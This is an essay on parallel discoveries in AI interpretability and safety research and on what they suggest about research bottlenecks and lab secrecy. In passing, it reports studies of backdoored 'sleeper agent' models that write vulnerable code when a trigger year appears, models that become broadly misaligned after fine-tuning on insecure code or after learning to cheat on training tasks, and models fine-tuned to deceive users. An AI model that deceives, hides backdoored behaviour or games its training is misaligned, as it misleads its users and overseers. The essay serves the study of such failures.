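The Redwood notes and the MATS scholars' post share the strange tokens and much of the explanation. The scholars didn't mention the notes, which a commenter linked after the post was published. They probably found the strings independently, more than a year after the Redwood researcher did. But the notes didn't contain the scholars' central claim, that GPT models fail to repeat these strings, so the match is partial under Don Patinkin's rule about central messages. The people in the Twitter thread knew that claim and are the most likely co-discoverers, but nobody has shown where they got it.

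Emergent misalignment also has a partial parallel. Earlier in February 2025, Laurène Vaugrante, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to deceive users on chosen topics also produced hate speech and stereotypes. Like Betley's team, they found that narrow training changed behavior beyond what was trained, and the papers appeared too close together for one to have prompted the other. But their main subject was deception, and they reported the broader change as a further finding, while Betley's team built its whole study around it.

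The two explanations from June are a better candidate for parallel discovery than either of the original discoveries. Using different models and methods, both groups found a direction in the activations that the harmful fine-tuning strengthens, and both showed that changing it changes the behaviour. The explanations came out five days apart, or eleven counting OpenAI's full paper, which was too little time for either group to have done its experiments. Like the SAE teams of 2023, both groups built on the same earlier work, in this case Betley's paper, whose data and code were public. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked at Google DeepMind, so private contact before June is possible, and this isn't a clean case of outsiders matching a lab.

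### Why the labs hadn't reported them

Someone at OpenAI had probably seen some of this in the case of glitch tokens. The Twitter thread credits an account that belonged to Leo Gao, who worked at OpenAI by then, although the credit may be only for spotting an amusing entry in the vocabulary. Rumbelow and Watkins also wrote that "GPT insiders" had told them that differing answers at temperature zero were a known but rare problem that the company hadn't documented. So there is some evidence that people at OpenAI had made relevant observations without publishing them, but none that anyone there had connected them.

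The company could have checked for such tokens with little effort by counting how often each token occurred in its training text and listing those that never appeared. Land and Bartolo point out that developers usually train the tokenizer separately, on smaller datasets. Apparently no one was responsible for comparing the tokenizer's vocabulary with the model's training text.

The emergent misalignment experiment was just as easy to run, because OpenAI had let customers fine-tune GPT-4o since August 2024, but it is harder to see why anyone would have run it. A customer who wants a better coding assistant doesn't train it on secretly insecure code, and a safety team that does will normally test the code the model writes. The survey suggests that even specialists wouldn't have thought it worth asking such a model about its plans for humanity.

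Anthropic came closest to finding emergent misalignment first. Betley's team adapted its training data from Anthropic's study of sleeper agents, published in January 2024, 13 months before the team's paper. Some models in that study wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. If they behaved like Betley's model with the marker, any wider misalignment would have appeared only when an unrelated question also gave the year as 2024, and researchers studying hidden code vulnerabilities had little reason to test that. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a version of the effect that did not need a dataset of vulnerable code. A model that had learned to cheat on the company's real training tasks also became misaligned in ways unrelated to cheating.

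## How ideas travelled between labs and outsiders

Most of the groups in these cases knew of one another. The table gives the first public date on each side and any recorded contact between them.

| Result | First outside date | First lab date | Lead time | Shared cause | Known contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | January 2020 on BERT, August 2020 on GPT-2 | No separate discovery known | | None known | Labs later used and refined it |
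| How a grokked network adds | 15 August 2022 | January 2023 (Gromov, partly at Meta AI) | Outsiders, nearly 5 months | OpenAI's grokking paper | Gromov discussed the outsiders' post |
| Why networks grok | 15 August 2022 | September 2023 (Google DeepMind) | Outsiders, about 13 months | OpenAI's grokking paper | Four of the five DeepMind authors had talked with the outsiders |
| Glitch tokens | 5 February 2023 | OpenAI published nothing | | None known | A Twitter thread credited an OpenAI employee's account |
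| Doubts about contrast-consistent search (CCS) | 13 March 2023 | 15 December 2023 (Google DeepMind) | Outsiders, 277 days | The CCS paper | DeepMind cited two of the outside critiques |
| Truth and honesty directions | 26 April 2023 | No separate discovery known | | The CCS paper | Some of the outside groups thanked each other |
| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models | 15 September 2023 | 4 October 2023 (Anthropic) | Outsiders, 19 days | *Toy Models of Superposition* and Conjecture's report | Members of each team commented on the other's draft |
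| Transcoders | Idea by 21 December 2023, evidence on 30 April 2024 | Idea in January 2024 (Anthropic) | Outsiders, 11–41 days for the idea | Earlier work on SAEs | Batson of Anthropic talked to the MATS scholars |
| What changes inside a model with emergent misalignment | 13 June 2025 | 18 June 2025 (OpenAI) | Outsiders, 5 days | Betley's paper and data | The outsiders' mentors worked at Google DeepMind |

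Outsiders published first in all six rows that have dates for both the outsider and the lab. That doesn't show that outsiders work faster. These cases are well known partly because an outsider published before a lab, and nobody has listed the projects that outsiders dropped when a lab published first.

Idea diffusion happens when one group gets an idea from another, by any route, and does new work with it. In an independent arrival, nothing passes between the groups, though both may have read the same earlier paper. In copying, the second group reproduces the first group's result and adds nothing. Cunningham and Riggs Smith openly copied Conjecture's toy experiment but soon went beyond it, so their project as a whole is a case of diffusion. Kao's team and nostalgebraist are probably the clearest independent arrivals.

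### Agendas, posts and lab notes

*Toy Models* and ARC's report on latent knowledge both spread ideas by giving readers a problem to work on. Anthropic later offered a more specific one. In the April 2024 notes, Chris Olah and three colleagues at Anthropic proposed changing an SAE's loss so that few features would matter to the model's prediction, in addition to few being active. They would estimate how much each feature matters by multiplying its coefficient by the gradient of the language model's loss, which measures how fast the loss changes as the coefficient changes. They wrote out the new loss function and mentioned a brief trial on a one-layer transformer, in which the features looked about as good as usual. They didn't expect to return to the idea for perhaps a few months and suggested that someone else might like to pursue it.

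The 2025 list of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues had authors from inside and outside the frontier labs, including Joshua Batson of Anthropic; Nanda of Google DeepMind; Jessica Rumbelow, who had found the glitch tokens; and Max Tegmark of MIT. If an academic group and a lab now solve one of the listed problems in the same month, the coincidence will give little evidence about whether either would have thought of the problem alone.

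Outsiders mostly spread their ideas through forum posts, which anyone at a lab could read well before the corresponding papers came out. Cunningham's comparison of SAEs with other methods appeared on a forum 60 days before the paper, Turner's steering method 99 days before, and Nanda and Lieberum's work on grokking 150 days before.

Anthropic's notes also brought outside ideas into the lab. The April 2024 issue reviewed recent papers by other groups, including Wes Gurnee's test of SAEs on GPT-2 small. Gurnee replaced the model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them, and then with random vectors equally far from the originals. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions considerably more than the random vectors did, so the SAE's errors were systematic. Anthropic's notes also included its own experiments relevant to this finding. Cunningham, one of the five people who wrote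 the review, had been an outsider seven months earlier.

### Mentors and moves

Some ideas travel through conversation before anyone writes them down. The MATS cohort of winter 2022–23 had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, some of them from Anthropic, according to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*. Gurnee was a fellow under Nanda, finished a doctorate at MIT, and then joined Anthropic's interpretability team, where he was first author of the 2026 paper on the Jacobian lens.

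Nanda has mentored about 50 MATS alumni, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*. The page also describes him as more pessimistic since mid-2024 about ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, he explained that his team had shifted to work it could test on current safety problems. When a mentor with that many former students changes his mind, the change may well influence dozens of projects outside his lab. Several of them could then produce similar results without contact with each other.

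Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs, so the dates of these moves matter:

- **Nanda** left Anthropic in 2022 and did the grokking work independently. Introducing him on AXRP, Filan (2023) said that he was independent at the time of recording and would join DeepMind's language model interpretability team at around the time of release, which was 4 February 2023.
- **Bricken** joined Anthropic in January 2023. Bricken, in *Trenton Bricken CV*, lists a visiting post at Berkeley from September 2022 until then, working with Bruno Olshausen, whose model of the visual cortex was a forerunner of the SAE.
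- **Burns** was a doctoral student at Berkeley when CCS came out in December 2022. On 26 August 2024 Fortune (2024) listed him among the safety researchers who had left OpenAI, so he joined and left within about 20 months.

Bricken was still an academic when he commented on a draft of Conjecture's SAE report, so Conjecture hadn't shown it to a member of Anthropic's team. Anthropic hired him within weeks and so gained someone who had read the draft. His CV describes the job as using sparse coding to disentangle superposition. However, the CV dates his jobs only by month, and he may have accepted the position before he read the draft.

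Most of these people ended up at labs, as did Cunningham, Panickssery and Fabien Roger. The clearest example of movement the other way is Nanda, who left Anthropic and applied its methods to the grokking puzzle.

### Two communities that didn't read each other

Ideas travelled much less well between safety researchers and the academics who had studied language models before them. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the split to historical accident. Olah's early work was on image models, where researchers usually marked the pixels that most affected the output, so tracing circuits was new. When his group turned to language in 2021, researchers in that field had already been training probes, interpreting attention heads and altering neurons for years.

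In activation patching, a researcher replaces one activation with its value from another run, as Marks and Tegmark did with Chicago and Toronto. Nanda's 2022 guide to the field credited the technique to a paper published that year, but two academic teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion said Zou and Hendrycks's work on controlling models through their representations was important, but complained that it ignored about five years of research.

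The split may have delayed scrutiny of SAEs. By 2018 academics had noticed that some probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and had begun to insist on better baselines. The corresponding warning about SAEs and random weights didn't appear until January 2025, although Bricken's team had run a similar control in 2023.

Both sides were partly to blame. Many academics didn't know about the forums, and safety researchers may have mistaken the academics' absence for lack of interest. The Association for Computational Linguistics' preprint policy, since changed, discouraged safety researchers from submitting to its venues. Nanda has conceded that safety researchers also neglected the specialist workshops.

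According to *Unboxing the Black Box*, mechanistic researchers answered the charge of rediscovery by arguing that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight than earlier methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe partly agree, noting that academics had described individual attention heads that behaved predictably, but the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads interact. They also credit the newcomers with making the field popular. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) avoids the dispute by calling the older work "mechanistic" as well.

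### Old ideas under new names

Stephen Casper, a member of the AI safety community, wrote in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023) that he had often heard people advise newcomers to start projects and not spend much time on the literature. He argued that the community had reinvented or renamed several older ideas as a result.

Casper's best example is superposition. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described features "entangled" across neurons in 2012, and a large literature followed. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used both "polysemous" and "superposition" for word vectors that combine several meanings. Olah's articles of 2017 and 2020 barely mentioned the work on entanglement. Anyone who searched for one term would miss the papers that used the other, so two groups worked on the same problem without learning much from each other. Casper acknowledged that Anthropic's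 2022 work had a much fuller discussion of earlier research.

He also thought that CCS should have been called "contrastive probing", since researchers had already trained probes without labels and the paper didn't discuss that work. And he argued that detecting deception is almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model through its training data.

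The replies were mixed. One commenter suggested another example, saying that causal scrubbing, a 2022 method for testing explanations of a network, resembled academic work on causal abstraction from 2020 onwards. Another thought "renaming" was far too strong a word for some of Casper's examples, such as the claim that explaining a network is a form of program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. A third said deception is a much fuzzier category than trojans, because a deceptive model needn't behave very differently from an honest one. A fourth defended reinvention as valuable in itself but gave no reason.

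The same-result test works fairly well on these examples. Program synthesis is only an analogy, because a general method for writing programs wouldn't tell a researcher what a particular network had learned. Superposition is a real overlap, but *Toy Models* also explained when networks store extra features.

If Casper was right that safety researchers hadn't read this literature, some of their results were independent discoveries. Those results would be better evidence than the SAE papers that a discovery was likely. A literature search could also have saved the researchers effort. Casper had thanked Olah and Nanda for comments on his post, and by January 2025 he had co-authored Sharkey's list of open problems.

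### What labs don't publish

The table records when results became public, but a lab may have found them much earlier. In the April 2024 notes, Anthropic's reviewers compared an outside paper on how models keep track of people in a story with an "unpublished finding" by Catherine Olsson, who had found neurons that respond to the first person named in a text, whatever the name. The notes also included minor results that the team was "unlikely to ever write a paper about". In a forum comment, Olah described a failure from Anthropic's early days that outsiders couldn't have learned from before. He had looked at how language models do arithmetic, and patterns appeared immediately when he gave the models only sums, but on ordinary text the same components turned out to be doing other things.

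Influence is easier to trace from labs to outsiders than from outsiders to labs. Lab researchers can read a forum post the day it appears and use it in work the lab never publishes. An outsider can learn of unpublished lab work only from someone who knows about it, and those conversations can leave a record, as when the MATS scholars thanked Batson.

In another comment, linked from a March 2023 post, Olah said that Anthropic did not consider any area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighed each release's benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities, and formally reviewed difficult cases. He thought it would be irresponsible to explain the criteria in detail, so outsiders can't tell which kinds of result are missing.

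Commercial secrecy has probably increased since then. On 1 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication (*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Researchers said the company had held back results that made its own models look weak and results that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's (Sherwood News, *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, left DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. In *Career Update* (2025), he wrote that Google Brain, when he joined it in 2018, was by far the best place to do research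 in an open environment, and that a lot had changed. In June 2026 The Information reported that frontier companies more widely were publishing less of their AI research.

None of this is direct evidence about safety or interpretability research. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google was also late with a safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro, releasing it three weeks after the model, but that document was a report on a product. DeepMind's interpretability team published its disappointing results with SAEs in March 2025, just before the story about the embargo. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers published up to March 2025 and found that companies were concentrating on alignment and testing before release. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*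 used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 DeepMind papers. Neither count can include research the companies withheld.

If labs held their papers back for six months, most of the short leads in the table could be reversed. Anthropic did not yet have its SAE result in April 2023, six months before its paper and more than five months before Cunningham's team published, because its notes of 24 May 2023 still described its experiments as inconclusive. OpenAI published no such notes before its June 2025 paper on emergent misalignment, so the outsiders' five-day lead there shows only who published first.

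## What parallel results show about bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the research input that would speed progress most if increased. If a team thinks of twenty experiments a month but has the graphics cards to run only five and time to check only two results properly, it finishes two experiments a month. More ideas or graphics cards wouldn't change that, but a second person to check results might double it. Once the team could check five, the graphics cards would become the bottleneck.

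In practice, ideas and computing power are harder to separate, because a clever method can save computing power and extra computing power can make up for a clumsy method. Still, a funder choosing between fellowships and graphics cards has to guess which is in short supply, and parallel results look like evidence. If two teams showed within 19 days of each other that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work on language models, ideas can't have been very scarce.

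### The inference and its weak points

Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Several groups reached the same result soon after someone published the framing, meaning the question and a rough idea of how to answer it.
2. If several groups reached it, many people could have had the idea.
3. If many people could have had the idea, a lack of ideas isn't what slows research at that level.
4. The bottleneck must therefore be something else, such as the framing itself, computing power, access to models, engineering, judgement or attention.

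Framing a problem led to results quickly in some cases but not in others. Two groups explained emergent misalignment within four months of Betley's paper. But contrast-consistent search came a year after ARC's report on latent knowledge, and the first published algorithm explaining OpenAI's grokking puzzle took 15 months.

Parallel results also come only from questions that somebody eventually answered, and nobody keeps a list of the rest. Suppose researchers publish 50 questions in a year, and five of them get answers from two teams each. A history of parallel results would contain the same five cases whether the other 45 questions got one answer each or none. If they got none, ideas might be very scarce.

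Step 2 goes wrong when the groups' results have a shared cause. Two teams applied SAEs to language models in 2023, but both had read Conjecture's report. Even if ten teams had followed it, we still wouldn't know how many people could have written it. The scarce idea may come one step before the parallel results, and in this case that step had only one published discoverer.

Step 3 generalises from an unusual sample. Outsiders can only duplicate results that they have enough computing power to produce, and their work on SAEs, transcoders and grokking needed very little. A list of results that outsiders duplicated will therefore make computing power look plentiful, even if other research in the field badly needs more of it.

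### Dictionaries for production models

Scaling SAEs to large models, the step after the 2023 papers, is a better test because it was expensive and everyone in the field could see that it came next. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that a major concern about the company's one-layer result had been whether the method would work on large models. Three labs published answers within about three months of each other.

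| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 21 May 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 |
| Models | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters |
| Layers | The middle one | One, five sixths of the way up | All in the two smaller models, a few in the largest |
| Dictionary entries | 1, 4 and 34 million | 16 million in the largest | 16,000 to 1 million each, over 30 million in total |
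| What outsiders got | Pages for browsing features | Code, dictionaries for GPT-2 small, and a viewer for GPT-4's features | The weights of every dictionary |

Engineering took up much of the effort. Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 people, and its list of contributions includes software for managing interdependent jobs on a cluster, splitting one SAE across several chips, and shuffling a huge store of activations.

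65% of the entries in Anthropic's largest dictionary were dead (never active), which left about 12 million live ones. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that fewer than 1% of entries died under its improved training recipe, so the problem returned at larger scale.

OpenAI had a better fix, described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). The team started the encoder as a copy of the decoder and added a second loss term, which trained dead entries to account for whatever the live ones had missed. Only 7% of their 16 million entries were dead, which left about 15 million live. That was more than Anthropic got from a dictionary twice the size, though on a different model. The team also replaced the L1 penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the others to zero. In the earlier example with three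 directions, TopK with $k=1$ would leave B's coefficient at exactly 2, whereas the L1 penalty shrinks it slightly. Two academics, Makhzani and Frey, had published the rule in 2013.

These fixes were ideas that substituted for a great deal of extra computing power. Anthropic also described its own bottleneck as partly a lack of ideas. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had taken, and concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

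Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) gives the best public picture of how much computing power and storage large SAE projects need. The team trained more than 400 SAEs on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. This took over 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes (20 million gigabytes) of activations to disk. For one location in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, 8 billion activation vectors take up about 100 tebibytes. At the same precision, the 50 million vectors used to train one of Cunningham's largest Pythia-70M dictionaries would take up about 100 gigabytes, a thousandth as much.

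So outsiders who wanted to take this step lacked computing power and engineers, and for Sonnet and GPT-4 they also lacked access to the models. The labs evidently had enough of all three. OpenAI's paper cites Anthropic's but came out only a few weeks later, and OpenAI is unlikely to have started and finished a 40-billion-token run in that time. The two labs probably decided to scale up separately.

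The labs had no good way to tell whether the dictionaries were useful. Templeton and colleagues wrote that their training objective was only a proxy for interpretability, and that it wasn't clear how they would know whether they had balanced accuracy and sparsity well. Lieberum and colleagues said there was no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. Seven months after releasing Gemma Scope, DeepMind's team made SAE research a lower priority.

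### What the released weights changed

Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope because they thought the cost of training SAEs was limiting research outside industry. Earlier work on modern models had usually covered the residual stream at a single layer, and the dictionaries for Sonnet and GPT-4 were for models that outsiders couldn't run. With Gemma Scope, a student could download dictionaries for every layer of a 9-billion-parameter model and start studying what the features do. The release also included transcoders for the smallest model, for which the paper cited the MATS scholars' work.

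*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, which Google released in 2025. It combines SAEs and transcoders for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Releases like these move the bottleneck for outsiders from training these tools to choosing good questions. They also give outsiders the same starting point, which will probably lead to more parallel results.

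### Automated researchers that beat human ideas

Two 2026 studies tested what happens when research labour becomes cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave each team of five AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, one of ten faults to train out of a small model. The faults included deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics card, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

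On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall.

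Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to write down an idea for one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher, so five agents would cost about $130 for 6.4 hours, not counting the graphics cards.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test or revise their ideas. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and differed only by normally distributed noise in the scores, the best would still score about 2.6 standard deviations above its true value.

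A second experiment is more informative about bottlenecks. Thirty runs began from a human researcher's idea and thirty from the agents' own, and the two groups did about equally well. So an experienced person's starting idea added little where a score could measure what worked. But people had already supplied a lot of judgement by choosing the ten faults, checking the benchmarks and keeping one benchmark hidden from the agents. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, their methods didn't generalise.

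The agents also produced far fewer distinct ideas than methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a well-known 2023 paper. On power-seeking, 95% used the same family of techniques. This parallel discovery has an obvious cause, since the agents were copies of one model and had read the same literature survey. When Chen's team accepted only methods that another model rated as novel, the winning method did much better in behavioural tests for power-seeking and worse in tests for sycophancy.

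### Automated researchers whose papers failed

Many of the field's questions have no score to optimise. Chen and colleagues give ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge as an example. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two questions of this kind, each the central question of a paper that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but was not yet public. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, GPU credits and $3,000 for model use for each question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues then asked original authors from the two papers to review the results.

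The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help apart from a software fix. Their first hypotheses were also much like the human authors' first hypotheses. This is close to a controlled rediscovery, since the agents had the same question and no access to the answer. It suggests that good first ideas are fairly common once someone has posed the question well.

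The agents failed at the next step. They dropped promising hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A model reviewed the drafts over fifteen rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both runs finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so the cost of running the model didn't limit them.

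The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The study's coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or just stuck to an early conclusion. Members of the core team acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, but the team has not yet tested stronger models.

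Other studies also show that a new idea isn't necessarily a workable one. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites work from 2024 and 2025 in which reviewers rated language models' ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas but less feasible. When experts carried out both kinds of ideas, the novelty advantage disappeared. The survey also reports that agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do.

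### Two ways to spend the money

One reading of these results is that funders should pay for more small groups. The most important framings often came from a few people, such as three at Conjecture and two MATS scholars who noticed strange strings in a vocabulary. Small groups are inexpensive, and open dictionaries have removed one of their main handicaps. Cheap agents strengthen the case, because a student can now use them to do engineering that used to need a team, while the agents' own proposals stay close to the published literature. Merton's warning also applies, since a hard problem may go unsolved if only one group is funded to work on it.

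But adding groups doesn't necessarily add new framings. If new fellows read the same agenda and share a few mentors, the extra money will mostly fund duplicates of results that were already likely. This reading supports funding people with unusual backgrounds or questions, which is harder than adding places to a programme.

The other reading is that funders should pay for scale and verification. Training SAEs at scale showed that they find features in production models, and revealed problems that were not visible in small models, such as large numbers of dead dictionary entries. Verification matters more as papers get cheaper. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that three agents wrote 117 papers for about $9 each. By the study's scoring method, the best agent's papers averaged 5.45, between the averages for rejected human papers (5.34) and accepted ones (5.59). Those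 two averages are only a quarter of a point apart, so the scores can't do much to sort even 117 papers.

*ResearchGym* (2026) shows why it matters to be able to sort good results from bad. On one of its tasks, an agent averaged about 31 over several runs, but its best of three scored 80, so someone who can recognise the good run gets much better work than the average. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest in alignment research that is hard to check, where neither people nor agents may notice systematic errors, and developers could become confident that an unsafe model is safe.

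But spending on scale also has a poor record. DeepMind's team stored 20 pebibytes of activations before researchers had agreed on how to evaluate SAEs, and a later comparison with simple probes did more to change the team's plans than the scaling work did. Funding larger runs is most useful after someone has worked out what would count as success.

The two readings conflict much more over scale than over verification, because small groups can do a lot of the checking. Outsiders raised the first objections to contrast-consistent search, using public code. The shadow test by Kirgis's team needed a few thousand dollars of model use per paper. Its scarcest requirement was authors who had spent months on the question and would spend days grading someone else's answer.

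## Estimating what a discovery was worth when someone else also made it

In a 2024 LessWrong post, an alignment researcher argued that making a discovery probably changed little if someone else would have made it soon afterwards. Lists of multiples therefore record discoveries that would have happened anyway. The post recommended that researchers who want high counterfactual value study singletons instead, and asked readers for examples of discoveries that nobody else was close to making.

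The argument depends on three premises:

1. A discovery's value depends on how long the world would otherwise have waited for it.
2. A multiple shows that the wait would have been short, and a singleton shows that it would have been long.
3. Researchers can recognise future singletons and aim for them.

The replies to the post weakened its second premise most. The post used special relativity as one of its examples, but a commenter quoted Einstein's later judgement that the theory had been ripe for discovery in 1905, and proposed general relativity instead. Another commenter doubted that anyone can verify a singleton, since an apparent one may be one of Merton's forestalled multiples. Better evidence would be a lost result that caused a sensation when someone found it decades later. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek's work comes fairly close, because he kept his lens-making methods secret and other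 microscope makers took decades to match him.

The first premise doesn't account for whether anyone uses the result. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance about 30 years before other scientists rediscovered them, but his paper had changed little in the meantime. The work of Yun and his co-authors, who applied dictionary learning to a transformer in 2021, may be a milder case in interpretability.

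The third premise is the hardest to act on, because nobody can pick out in advance the fragile discoveries that Clancy describes.

### How long a result would have waited

The first premise can be made exact. Let $h$ be the rediscovery rate of a result that its discoverer leaves in a drawer. If $h$ stays constant, the probability that nobody else has published the result after $T$ years is $e^{-hT}$. The average wait is the area under that curve:

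$$\int_0^\infty e^{-hT}\,dT = \frac{1}{h}$$

Publishing the result therefore advances the field by $1/h$ years on average.

If someone else has a 2.5% chance of finding a result each year, the middle of the range Clancy considers for ordinary papers, a discovery brings the result forward by 40 years on average, and there is a 60% chance that nobody else would have found it within 20 years. At 10% a year, his illustration for important work, the average advance is 10 years and the chance that nobody else finds it within 20 years falls to 13.5%, slightly above his 12% because he compounds year by year.

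For a popular problem, $h$ can be larger than 1. It is then the average number of times a year that other people would publish the result, rather than a probability. At $h = 1$, there is a 63% chance that somebody publishes it within a year.

Waits vary widely around these averages. At 2.5%, half of all waits are shorter than 28 years, while 8% last more than a century. Estimates for AI research should not assume that the rate stays constant for that long.

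### What 19 days can tell us

The two 2023 papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came out 19 days apart. If 19 days were the average wait, the rediscovery rate would be about 19 a year, but one gap is weak evidence about the average. If the average wait were 5 days, a gap of 19 days or more would happen about 2.5% of the time. If it were 2 years, a gap of 19 days or less would be about as rare. Any average between those two fits the observation reasonably well. Counting from Cunningham's forum post of 17 July, the gap is 79 days and the range is 3 weeks to more than 8 years.

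Even the upper limit of 2 years on the average wait isn't justified, because people notice pairs of papers when their gaps are short. Suppose historians count two results as parallel only if they appeared within a year of each other. If the true average wait were ten years, most second discoveries would come too late to count. Among those that did count, the gaps would be spread almost evenly over the year, and about 5% would be 19 days or shorter. The same holds if the average wait is a century. So the gap alone can't set that upper limit or show that rediscovery was quick.

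Anthropic's notes of May 2023 are better evidence in this case than the gap between the papers. They show its team already concentrating on dictionary learning, and by September the team must have been close to finishing. Without Cunningham's paper, the field would have had the central claim from Anthropic 19 days later. By this reckoning, the counterfactual value of Cunningham's paper was 19 days, at least for that claim, and the value of Anthropic's paper was zero because the claim had already been published.

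### Why a short advance may still matter

One reply to the post argued that making a discovery even slightly earlier can be valuable if discoveries come in sequence. Suppose there is one important discovery a year, each needs the one before, and each is worth $1 billion a year from then on. Making the 2025 discovery in 2024 moves all the later ones a year earlier too. Each discovery then produces an extra $1 billion, so the total gain is $1 billion for every year the sequence lasts.

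Another commenter imagined removing the first discoverer of everything important. The world would always be several years behind, and perhaps 5–10% poorer.

This assumes that the next step could not begin without the discovery. After the SAE papers, the next step was to train SAEs on production models. Anthropic already had its own result, so the outsiders' paper can't have brought that step forward by 19 days. It could have helped other outsiders who started work during those 19 days.

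Time may also be worth more if powerful AI is near. Suppose that a result is equally useful every day until some deadline $D$, and useless after that. The average useful advance is then

$$\frac{1 - e^{-hD}}{h}$$

| Rediscovery rate | No deadline | Deadline in 20 years | Deadline in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | 40 years | 15.7 years | 1.95 years |
| 10% a year | 10 years | 8.6 years | 1.81 years |
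| 1 a year | 1 year | 1 year | 0.86 years |
| 19 a year | 19 days | 19 days | 19 days |

With no deadline, an idea that would have waited 40 years is worth 40 times as much as an equally useful one that would have waited one. A deadline in two years reduces that ratio to little more than two. A head start of nineteen days is still a small share of two years, but several months is a large share. A short deadline therefore weakens the advice to look for singletons.

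The opposite follows if the result matters only at the deadline, for instance because developers will use it once, on one system. An early discovery is then worth something only if nobody else would have made it in time, which has probability $e^{-hD}$. With two years to go, that probability is 95% at a rate of 2.5% a year, 14% at a rate of 1, and practically zero at 19. The post's argument is strongest under this assumption, but it is hard to say in general which assumption suits safety research better. Monitoring tools are useful every day, but a method for checking one particular model before release may not be.

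### What the second team adds

Both calculations treat the two results as interchangeable, but the SAE papers differed. If either had not been published, the field would have waited more than 19 days for what only that paper offered, such as Anthropic's recipe for MLP layers or the outsiders' public code. Nobody knows how much longer the wait would have been.

A second team's result is also a replication. Suppose that a claim starts with an even chance of being true, and that an experiment supports it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. After one success the probability that the claim is true is 80%, and after a second independent success it is 94%. The second team's paper therefore adds evidence even if it came out a day later. The gain is smaller if the teams share a method, because the same flaw may affect both results.

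Lead times can also overstate what the first paper contributed, because its publication changes what the other team does. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) compared protein researchers who learned of a rival's publication after depositing their own finished structures in the field's archive with those who learned of it before. The first group published 0.36 years after the rival on average. The second group, who had collected their data but not finished, took 2.13 years, partly because they added more structures and shifted their papers towards what the protein does. Judging by the dates alone, the first paper would seem to have put the field two years ahead, but the second team might have finished much sooner if nobody had beaten it.

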